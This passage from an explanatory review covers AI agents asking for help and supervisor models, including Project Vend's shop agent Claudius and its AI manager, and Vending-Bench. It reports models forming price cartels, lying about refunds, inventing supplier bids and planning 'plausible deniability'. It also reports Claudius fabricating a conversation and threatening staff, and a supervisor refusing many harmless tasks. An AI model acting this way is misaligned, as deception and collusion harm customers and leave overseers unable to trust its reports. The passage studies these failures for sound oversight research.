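Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and up to 1 on the rare ones. If training keeps choosing levels with high regret, the mouse gets more practice on the rare ones until it learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that comes close enough to minimising its worst-case regret can't have this fault on any mix of the levels considered.

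Their experiments support the idea, with some exceptions. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the two goals in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that 2% was enough in an earlier CoinRun experiment. Choosing levels by regret worked with smaller shares. The strongest version succeeded in every game even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used a solver that calculated the best possible score on each level. One of the regret methods, using an estimate based on past scores instead of a solver, did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests.

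This remedy changes the agent's weights, so it can correct the goal without a mentor being available. It requires levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct on those levels. Asking for help is more useful when the goals diverge in a situation the developer didn't foresee, but a trigger designed before release is also most likely to miss such a situation.

### Asking in other simulated tasks

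In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including video games, grid mazes and robot arm tasks. They trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask. As in CoinRun, the agent had no access to the expert or the test conditions while learning when to ask.

Danesh and colleagues also deducted points for each request for help. If an expert earns an average of 0.2 points per step and the penalty is set at half that, each request loses the agent 0.1 points. An agent that earns 10 points with 30 requests then scores 7. They tested several penalties, because the best rule when the penalty is small may be a poor one when it is large.

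No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random again beat more complicated methods in several. The researchers also trained policies directly on the test conditions to estimate the best achievable results. In 15 environments, policies that received raw observations did better than those limited to the agent's internal information. This suggests that the missing coin was one case of a wider problem, in which an agent trained to work alone doesn't develop features useful for deciding when to ask.

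Unlike in the CoinRun study, rules based on the agent's uncertainty clearly beat the Deep-SVDD detector in 10 environments. The type of change may explain the difference. For their version of CoinRun, Danesh and colleagues made the levels harder but kept the goal the same. An agent may well be uncertain when it faces a difficult jump, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can run past a coin confidently. A trigger that detects lack of skill may therefore miss a wrong goal.

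The same caution applies when the expert is a language model. *When to ASK* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that consults a small or medium-sized language model only in states where the agent is uncertain.

### What carries over to language models

A CoinRun agent learns about coins only from playing CoinRun, whereas a language model learns about charities, volunteers and money from a vast amount of text. The food bank's agent can write a good call for volunteers when the manager asks for one, so its features must represent volunteers in some form. If it still posts only appeals, that information does not affect what it does, which is a different fault from the one Trinh and colleagues diagnosed.

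The help was also unusually simple. The mentor always answered at once, and its move replaced the agent's, so the agent couldn't misunderstand or ignore it. The agent didn't learn from the answers, so it had to ask again at the next ledge. A language model, by contrast, has to decide that it needs help, write a useful question and apply the reply to work that may continue for hours.

Tests from 2026 examine these abilities, though they use incomplete instructions or difficult tasks instead of a wrongly learned goal. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed essential information or made it confusing. Each task had three to five gaps, most of which became apparent only after the agent started working. The agent could ask a simulated human questions, and the simulated human supplied the missing information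 if the question addressed one of the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask. On programming tasks, its rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on programming. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best model.)

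These drops make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task. Claude asked about 61.2% of the gaps in database tasks. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it resolves all four 14% of the time. With three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%, close to Claude's actual result.

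GPT models tended to act on false beliefs without detecting a gap, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Claude often did detect a gap. In 45% of what the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its answer anyway. A trigger that searches the agent's reasoning for such statements might help Claude but would do little for the GPT models.

Newer models still rarely ask in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On its information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Only 24% of all the models' questions were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about a requirement the user had already stated.

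Training can improve how agents ask for help. HiL-Bench trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found in the instructions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database work also improved its questions in programming. This transfer is encouraging because the successful asking policies in CoinRun had trained under the same conditions in which they were tested. But each HiL-Bench test used only 30 new tasks, and people had deliberately put gaps in all of them. An agent that learns to look for missing instructions won't necessarily question a goal that seems complete.

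### When advice arrives and whether the agent uses it

Late questions are a problem for language models too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal had a success rate of 0.40, counting the best of three attempts. Learning the detail a tenth of the way through raised the rate to 0.78, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. Information about which data to use remained useful until about halfway.

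When the models decided for themselves whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These sessions used office tasks from another benchmark, so they are only roughly comparable with the tool-use results. Still, a question about the goal asked halfway through probably comes too late to save much work.

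Companies already sell agents with a mentor that advises only when asked. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper model that does the work and decides when to consult a stronger one. Anthropic reports that adding Claude Opus as an adviser raised Claude Haiku's score on a web research benchmark from 19.7% to 41.2%. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation warns that without extra instructions the working model "tends to under-call the advisor" in some fields, especially coding. It recommends telling the model to consult the adviser before committing to an approach and again before declaring the work finished.

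In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of timing such consultations. They paired Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested the pair on 50 software repairs, three times each.

| Who or what decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 18.0% |
| The agent's own planning component | 0.41 | 29.3% |
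| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| Fixed rules based on Anthropic's advice | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| A separate controller that learned from practice tasks | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| The stronger model does all the work | Not applicable | 62.0% |

The planning component did about as well as asking at random, with a sixth as many consultations, so its requests seem to have been better chosen than the CoinRun agent's. Its main fault was that it asked too rarely. The controller, trained on 50 other repairs, used simple facts about the work rather than the model's confidence, such as how far the work had progressed, whether an error had appeared and whether the adviser had already helped. Its advantage over asking at random was smaller on a more varied set of computer tasks (34.7% against 30.7%), so an operator would do best to train the controller on work like the agent's own.

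More than half of the controller's consultations on software repairs came just before the agent delivered its work. This is consistent with the results on early questions, because an adviser can find a fault in finished code while there is still time to fix it. But a late question about the goal may mean starting again, and the food bank's agent can't take back an appeal that people have already read.

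Some repairs still failed after the controller improved the timing of advice. Sowietzki and colleagues found that the main fault in 58% of these failures was that the agent had received relevant advice but not acted on it. In customer service tasks, by contrast, agents ignored less than 7% of the advice. The CoinRun experiment could not have revealed this problem because its mentor took over the controls.

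## An office shop run by an agent with an AI manager

An agent can ignore an adviser more easily than a manager that has to approve its spending. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office as part of Project Vend. After the shop lost money, they gave the agent such a manager, which was also an AI model.

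### A shopkeeper that gave away its stock

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Anthropic's report on this first phase, *Project Vend*, quotes the system prompt, which told Claudius to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs charged it by the hour for physical work such as restocking but answered its questions for free, so Claudius could consult a human mentor whenever it liked.

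The customers were Anthropic's employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers easily talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Metal cubes had become a craze in the office after one employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's worst loss came from buying a lot of them and selling them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

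Claudius was told to make money but kept giving it away. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to grant requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. It may have been just as generous on its first day, so this may not have been goal drift.

Advice helped only briefly. One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

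A correction from a human could make matters worse. On 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The behaviour stopped after Claudius wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security team had met with it and explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

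### The manager's powers

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers phase two, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Its new manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. Cash also told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. Cash was a supervisor in the sense used here because it could refuse a discount even when Claudius had no doubts about offering one.

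In one message, Cash praised Claudius for taking $408.75 that day and set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. Cash gave the total so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80. The error is small, but checking the shop's figures was a large part of the manager's job.

A bigger problem is that the target was for revenue, whereas Claudius's task in phase one had been to make a profit. A shop can reach a revenue target by selling tungsten cubes below cost, and only the rule about margins discouraged that.

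### What changed under the manager

Anthropic reports these changes after Cash took over.

| Measure | Result under the manager |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Requests for lenient treatment of customers that Cash refused | Over 100 |
| Requests for lenient treatment that Cash approved | About eight times as many as it refused |
| Refunds | Tripled |
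| Store credits | Doubled |

Cash approved about eight requests in nine. Some of these approvals may have been right, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund. But Anthropic counts refunds and store credits as a complete loss of revenue, whereas a discount loses only part of the price.

A large fall in discounts can therefore hide a rise in costs. Suppose that in one month the shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10, which costs it $300. The next month it gives 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds. The 20 discounts cost $40 and the 30 refunds cost $300, so the shop is now $40 worse off than before. (These amounts are invented, as Anthropic did not publish the numbers behind its percentages.)

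This could have happened without either model intending it. A customer who can't get a discount may complain and receive a refund instead, and each decision can look reasonable by itself. A limit on the combined value of discounts, gifts, refunds and credits would have been harder to get around than a rule about any one of them.

The shop started to make money in phase two, and weeks with a loss became rare. However, Anthropic made many other changes around the same time. It used newer models, rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave Claudius software for tracking customers. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, which alone should have prevented some sales at a loss. Claudius also got a web browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before placing an order. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, often at a profit,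 and the business expanded to New York and London.

The customers, Anthropic's employees, also gradually tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Fewer requests would have meant fewer discounts even without a manager, so Cash can't be credited with the whole 80% fall. It can't be credited with the profits either. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

The refusals are the best evidence in the manager's favour, because each one stopped a concession that Claudius had asked to make. Even so, their number may overstate Cash's effect, because an agent that knows someone else will decide may forward requests it would otherwise have refused. By the end, Anthropic had two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London, so it could have learned more by giving the agent a manager at only some of them.

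Anthropic thinks procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Anthropic's prompts made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and estimated waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic did not test this separately either, and the better tools arrived in the same phase. Still, a procedure would plausibly work because looking up a supplier's price gives the agent a fact it didn't have, while a manager that reads only the agent's request has no new information to judge it by.

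### Nights of praise and a contract for onions

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". It claimed to have taken the business from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents, although the shop's machines were in three cities on two continents. Claudius called these claimed results the "absolute pinnacle of achievement".

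Anthropic compares these conversations to earlier ones between Claude 4 models, which drifted into spiritual language. Ayrey's two copies of Claude 3 Opus had done much the same in the Infinite Backrooms. A feedback loop probably contributed, in which each agent's praise entered the other's context, the other replied with slightly more praise, and no customer interrupted them. The manager was supposed to check Claudius's judgement, but it made the problem worse by giving Claudius someone to agree with. More forceful prompts eventually reduced the rambling, though a limit on how many messages the agents could exchange without hearing from a person might have done so more simply.

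Cash also missed mistakes during ordinary business. A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the supplier's price and the agreed price. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and at $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

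Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law, but the contract was a poor one anyway. Cash had taken $0.65 as the midpoint of one supplier's price range and added no fee, so the shop would take on risk with no expected profit, even though Cash had insisted on a 50% margin for everything Claudius sold.

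Claudius's other mistakes show how much the arrangement depended on people. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius it had no authority to hire anyone, and it replied that the offer would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. The manager might in principle have stopped the hiring, but a human did so first.

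Claudius could also lose track of who its manager was. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the CEO. Staff had to give the position back to Cash. A supervisor's veto gives little protection if a customer can persuade the agent to accept a different supervisor, so the software should determine who the supervisor is, and the agent should not be able to change it.

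Anthropic also put the shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the agent was soon manipulated there.

### When manager and shopkeeper share a model

Anthropic attributes Cash's failure partly to Cash and Claudius being the same underlying model, with many of the same blind spots. Its report on phase one had warned that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons.

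A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that Claudius misjudges a share $p$ of requests, and that Cash would misjudge the same share if it saw them all. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Both get a request wrong with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), the agent and the manager are both wrong 1% of the time, so the manager catches nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. At $\rho = 0.5$, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, and the manager catches fewer than half. If they always make the same mistakes ($\rho = 1$), both are wrong 10% of the time, and the manager catches none, even if its other decisions are sensible.

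The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by giving Claudius a manager built on another company's model. Such a manager might have made some of the same mistakes for other reasons. Claudius supplied much of what Cash knew about a request, and may have made a concession sound more reasonable than it was. Reading Claudius's messages all day may also have influenced Cash, much as another model's record influenced the simulated traders.

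Anthropic also suspects that the models' training to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This would be hard to fix by switching suppliers, because other companies also train their models to be helpful. But Andon Labs found in simulations of the same kind of shop that models from different companies differ in their business dealings.

### Simulated shops that were told to maximise money

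In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, each model's score is an average over five runs. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible. In a version called the Arena, several agents run competing machines at one location and can email one another. Customers there almost always pick the cheapest option.

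Claudius was too generous, but recent Claude models were not. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. At the end of its simulated year, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, according to Claude World, a site that retells Andon Labs' report on that model.

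Andon Labs found none of this deception in Opus 4.8, though the model still fixed prices. In one run it wrote that price coordination did not seem to break the simulation's rules, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also ran the business worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine nearly empty.

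Claude Fable 5 was a step backwards. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which the model competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and started every price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence for a difference is moderate.

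In its written reasoning, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A supervisor that read only Fable 5's emails might miss this intention, which is stated plainly in the reasoning.

Claude Opus 5 then set a record on the benchmark, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The model made up bids from rival suppliers, broke truces with competitors and ignored refunds. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising a TechCrunch report, reports 11 broken agreements for Opus 5 and two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of Sol persuading its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then cutting its own price to $2.14. The drinks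 cost $1.50 each, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each to become the cheapest seller.

| Model | Conduct that Andon Labs reported | Business results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing, deception, pressure on rivals | Best score on Vending-Bench 2 as of June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing, but less often | Well below Opus 4.7; behind GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier | Below Opus 4.7; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
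| GPT-5.5 | Accepted no price-fixing against Fable 5 | Ahead of Opus 4.8 in one set of Arena runs and Fable 5 in another |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented bids, broke truces, ignored refunds | Record score on Vending-Bench 2 |

Misconduct did not always bring more profit. GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 without joining its cartels. But the two Claude models that held the best score, one after the other, were both deceptive, so a company that chose a model by profit alone could easily end up with one that cheats.

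Andon Labs told the agents to maximise their bank balance and scored them on nothing else. Nothing here suggests that they came to value money on their own or drifted towards it. Withholding a refund saves money, and the simulated customer can't sue or tell friends. The instruction has the same problem as the food bank manager's "Maximise donations", and the first remedy is a better instruction. Andon Labs could add a sentence that forbids lying and price-fixing, then count how many of the cartels disappear.

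The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. This makes it hard to predict how the same models would treat real customers. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from the real world. A model that mistook a real shop for a simulated one could use the same reasoning and harm real customers.

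Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran Claudius late in phase two, had refused to collude in Vending-Bench, writing that "ethics and integrity matter more". When Opus 4.8 refused, it was usually for fear of a penalty. The niceness that cost the office shop money and Sonnet 4.5's refusal to collude may have come from the same training. If so, a developer who trains a model to bargain harder would need to check that it hasn't also become less honest.

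### Andon Market and its human supervisors

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells snacks, candles, books and games. An agent called Luna, built on Claude models, manages it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and that the founders say they want to monitor every interaction and measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as promising that, "for now", "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

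Luna's supervision differs from Claudius's. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), a guardrail system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule, so that staff can step in through Slack. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website, describes Luna making most decisions alone and consulting "the Board" when it gets stuck. Humans therefore serve as both Luna's mentors and its supervisors.

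This system helped little when an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy after the shop opened but later lost track of it, and the lateness continued for months. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

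If the attendance policy was only in Luna's memory, a system that compares Luna's behaviour with the system prompt had no rule to check the lateness against. Luna was also unlikely to ask about a policy it had lost track of. A person had to notice the problem and raise it, and the two questions strongly suggested what to do. The dismissal is therefore better evidence that Luna can apply a policy when reminded than that it can manage staff.

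Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. In July, another employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded no issue. Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, the model that had started the cartels in the Arena a month earlier. The same weights produced ruthless competition in the Arena and indulgent management in the shop, so neither behavior could have been safely predicted from the other.

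Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Mona has a lease, a budget and "full operational authority", according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes examples of its early mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". They understood the kitchen better than Mona did, but it asked for their view only after the eggs had arrived. A rule to check unusual orders with them first would have added almost no work.

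Andon Market's financial results have been poor so far. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report from April, put the shop's losses at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that it needed about $500 a day to break even. If that figure refers to sales, it is too low, because at a 50% margin $500 of sales leaves $250, which would just cover the rent of $7,500 a month and leave nothing for wages. In mid-September News Anyway reported that the shop was still not profitable, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local journalist's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

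In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company can afford losses that an ordinary shopkeeper couldn't, and its staff have a professional interest in reading Luna's logs. Andon Labs has announced that it is opening its platform to others. An outside operator who wants the same protection will need somebody to read the alerts, review dismissals and notice when the agent has forgotten its own rules.

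## Supervisor models that check or reweight each action

A supervisor model needs a standard for judging an agent's actions. Seymour Cash could refuse a discount, but it had little to judge one by beyond a profit margin and whatever the shopkeeper told it. Researchers have tried written rules, which a language model applies to an agent's plan, and numerical scores, which small classifiers give to each possible action. Both methods steer the agent without retraining it.

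### One lunch order through the superego agent

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a second model that reads an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. This "superego agent" is named after Freud's term for the part of the mind that acts as a conscience. It applies the same "universal ethical floor" for everyone, which rules out serious harm and illegal acts. It also applies "creed constitutions", lists of rules that the user picks from a library, such as a vegan diet or Jewish dietary law. The user chooses how strictly to apply each constitution, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement).

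Suppose the food bank's manager lets her agent order lunch for twelve volunteers, one of whom has a severe nut allergy. She sets a nut allergy constitution to 5 and a vegan one to 3. The agent plans to order bread, butter and a pesto made with cashews.

1. The superego agent compares the plan with the ethical floor. A violation would mean an immediate block, but lunch passes.
2. It checks the plan against both constitutions. The pesto breaks the allergy rule and the butter breaks the vegan rule.
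3. Because the allergy rule is at level 5, it blocks the order and can tell the agent why. The agent replaces the pesto with tomato sauce.
4. Only the butter now breaks a rule, and level 3 doesn't call for a block. The superego agent changes the butter to margarine, and the order goes ahead.

If the rules are ambiguous, the superego agent can also pause the order and ask the manager.

### What the benchmarks tested

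Watson and colleagues tested the superego agent on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AgentHarm. From HarmBench, they used prompts that people had written to get past models' safety training. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents to carry out with tools, and a matching set of harmless tasks. The baseline was the same agent without the superego.

| Measure | Agent's model | Without superego | With superego |
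|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 12% | About 2% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 96.6% |
| Harmless tasks refused, AgentHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 5% | About 50% |
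| Harmless tasks refused, AgentHarm | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 come from the final version of the rules. Watson and colleagues report 100% refusal of harmful tasks in their abstract, but that figure comes from an earlier version, under which the superego agent also refused 52.3% of harmless tasks. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, the earlier version would refuse all 10 along with about 518 harmless ones. Most operators would prefer the final version, which would miss about one harmful request in every three such batches but refuse only about 22 harmless ones per batch.

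Watson and colleagues achieved this improvement with two rounds of plain-English edits to the rules. For example, they told the superego agent to assume that a user with access to an account is allowed to use it. Written rules have the advantage that nobody had to collect data or train a model to make these changes. However, they revised the rules after seeing results on AgentHarm and then tested them on the same tasks. They avoided rules for particular test prompts, but new tasks would be a better check. They also reviewed by hand 19 earlier refusals of "harmless" tasks, and judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken.

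These benchmarks measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests such as fraud, which nearly everyone would want it to do. They don't measure how well it follows the values the constitutions are meant to cover, on which reasonable people differ. Watson and colleagues ran the benchmarks with only the ethical floor and no vegan, religious or professional constitution. The paper describes experiments on allergies and on conflicts between rules but reports no success rates for them.

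A test of values could give the agent the same lunch order with the vegan constitution at levels 1, 3 and 5, and check whether the food changes as the user would expect. A comparison with the ethical floor in the agent's own system prompt is also needed to tell how much of the improvement comes from the second model and how much from better instructions.

### Mixing scores into the agent's choices

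*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes test-time policy shaping, a method that changes the probabilities of an agent's actions instead of judging its plan.

They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games that Pan and others released in 2023. The player reads a scene and chooses from a list of actions. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels showing which actions involve killing, deceiving, stealing and other violations, how much power they bring, and whether they make other characters worse off. Ruthless choices often earn points, so researchers can measure how many points an agent gives up by behaving well.

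Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent to earn points in each of ten games. The agent estimates the future points $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in scene $s$. A standard function called softmax turns these estimates into probabilities $P_{\text{RL}}(a)$, with higher estimates getting higher probabilities. The researchers also trained a small classifier for each ethical attribute, using other games from the collection. For $N$ chosen attributes, the classifiers' preferences are

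$$P_{\text{attribute}}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{softmax}\big(\sigma_i C_i(a)\big).$$

Here $C_i(a)$ is the raw score for attribute $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is $-1$ to discourage the attribute or $+1$ to encourage it. The final policy mixes the two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)P_{\text{RL}}(a)+\alpha P_{\text{attribute}}(a).$$

At $\alpha=0$, the agent follows its training alone, and at $\alpha=1$ it follows the classifiers alone.

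In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the agent's training gives killing a probability of 0.8 and leaving him alive 0.2. The killing classifier gives the two actions raw scores of 2 and 0, which become probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88 once the sign is reversed. (These numbers are invented.) With $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of killing is

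$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.12=0.46.$$

It falls to about 0.26 at $\alpha=0.8$ and to 0.12 at $\alpha=1$. The method makes killing less likely but doesn't forbid it, whereas the superego agent can block an action outright.

The same value of $\alpha$ can also have different effects in different games. If this game awarded ten times as many points, the gap between the agent's estimates would grow tenfold and its preference for killing the man would rise from 0.8 to nearly 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, the agent would then kill him 56% of the time. An operator would therefore need to choose $\alpha$ separately for each task.

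### The points lost to better conduct

The table combines the main results with further settings from the appendix to the extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). Points are shown as a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
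| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Shaped, $\alpha=0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Shaped, $\alpha=0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Shaped, $\alpha=1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |

Each shaped agent targeted one attribute. The deception and killing columns each show results for the agents that targeted that attribute, while the column for all violations averages over agents with different targets.

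Shaping clearly reduced the agent's bad conduct but also sharply lowered its score. At $\alpha=0.5$, the agent kept only about a fifth of the points it had gained over random play through training, and at $\alpha=1$, it scored no more than the random agent.

The agent with an artificial conscience did much better on this trade-off. It earned 27.7% of the points, compared with 19.2% for the shaped agent at $\alpha=0.2$, with about as many violations overall. During its training, a classifier lowered the estimated value of harmful actions, so the agent could learn other ways to earn points. Shaping changes each choice as it comes up and can't teach the agent a better plan for the rest of the game, which probably explains much of the difference. Shaping is still useful when retraining is impossible, and it reduced deception further when that was its target.

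Scores varied greatly between games. For the agent trained only for points, the killing score averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and seeking money were not statistically significant. The published results are also inconsistent in places. At $\alpha=1$, the score for physical harm is 62 in the main results and 91 in the appendix.

The classifiers often raised false alarms. The killing classifier caught 94% of the actions labelled as killing, but its published scores imply that only about one in nine of its alarms was correct. False alarms do less damage in this method than in a system that blocks every flagged action, because only the differences between the available actions' scores matter. If every action in a scene gets the same high score, the scores don't favor any of them.

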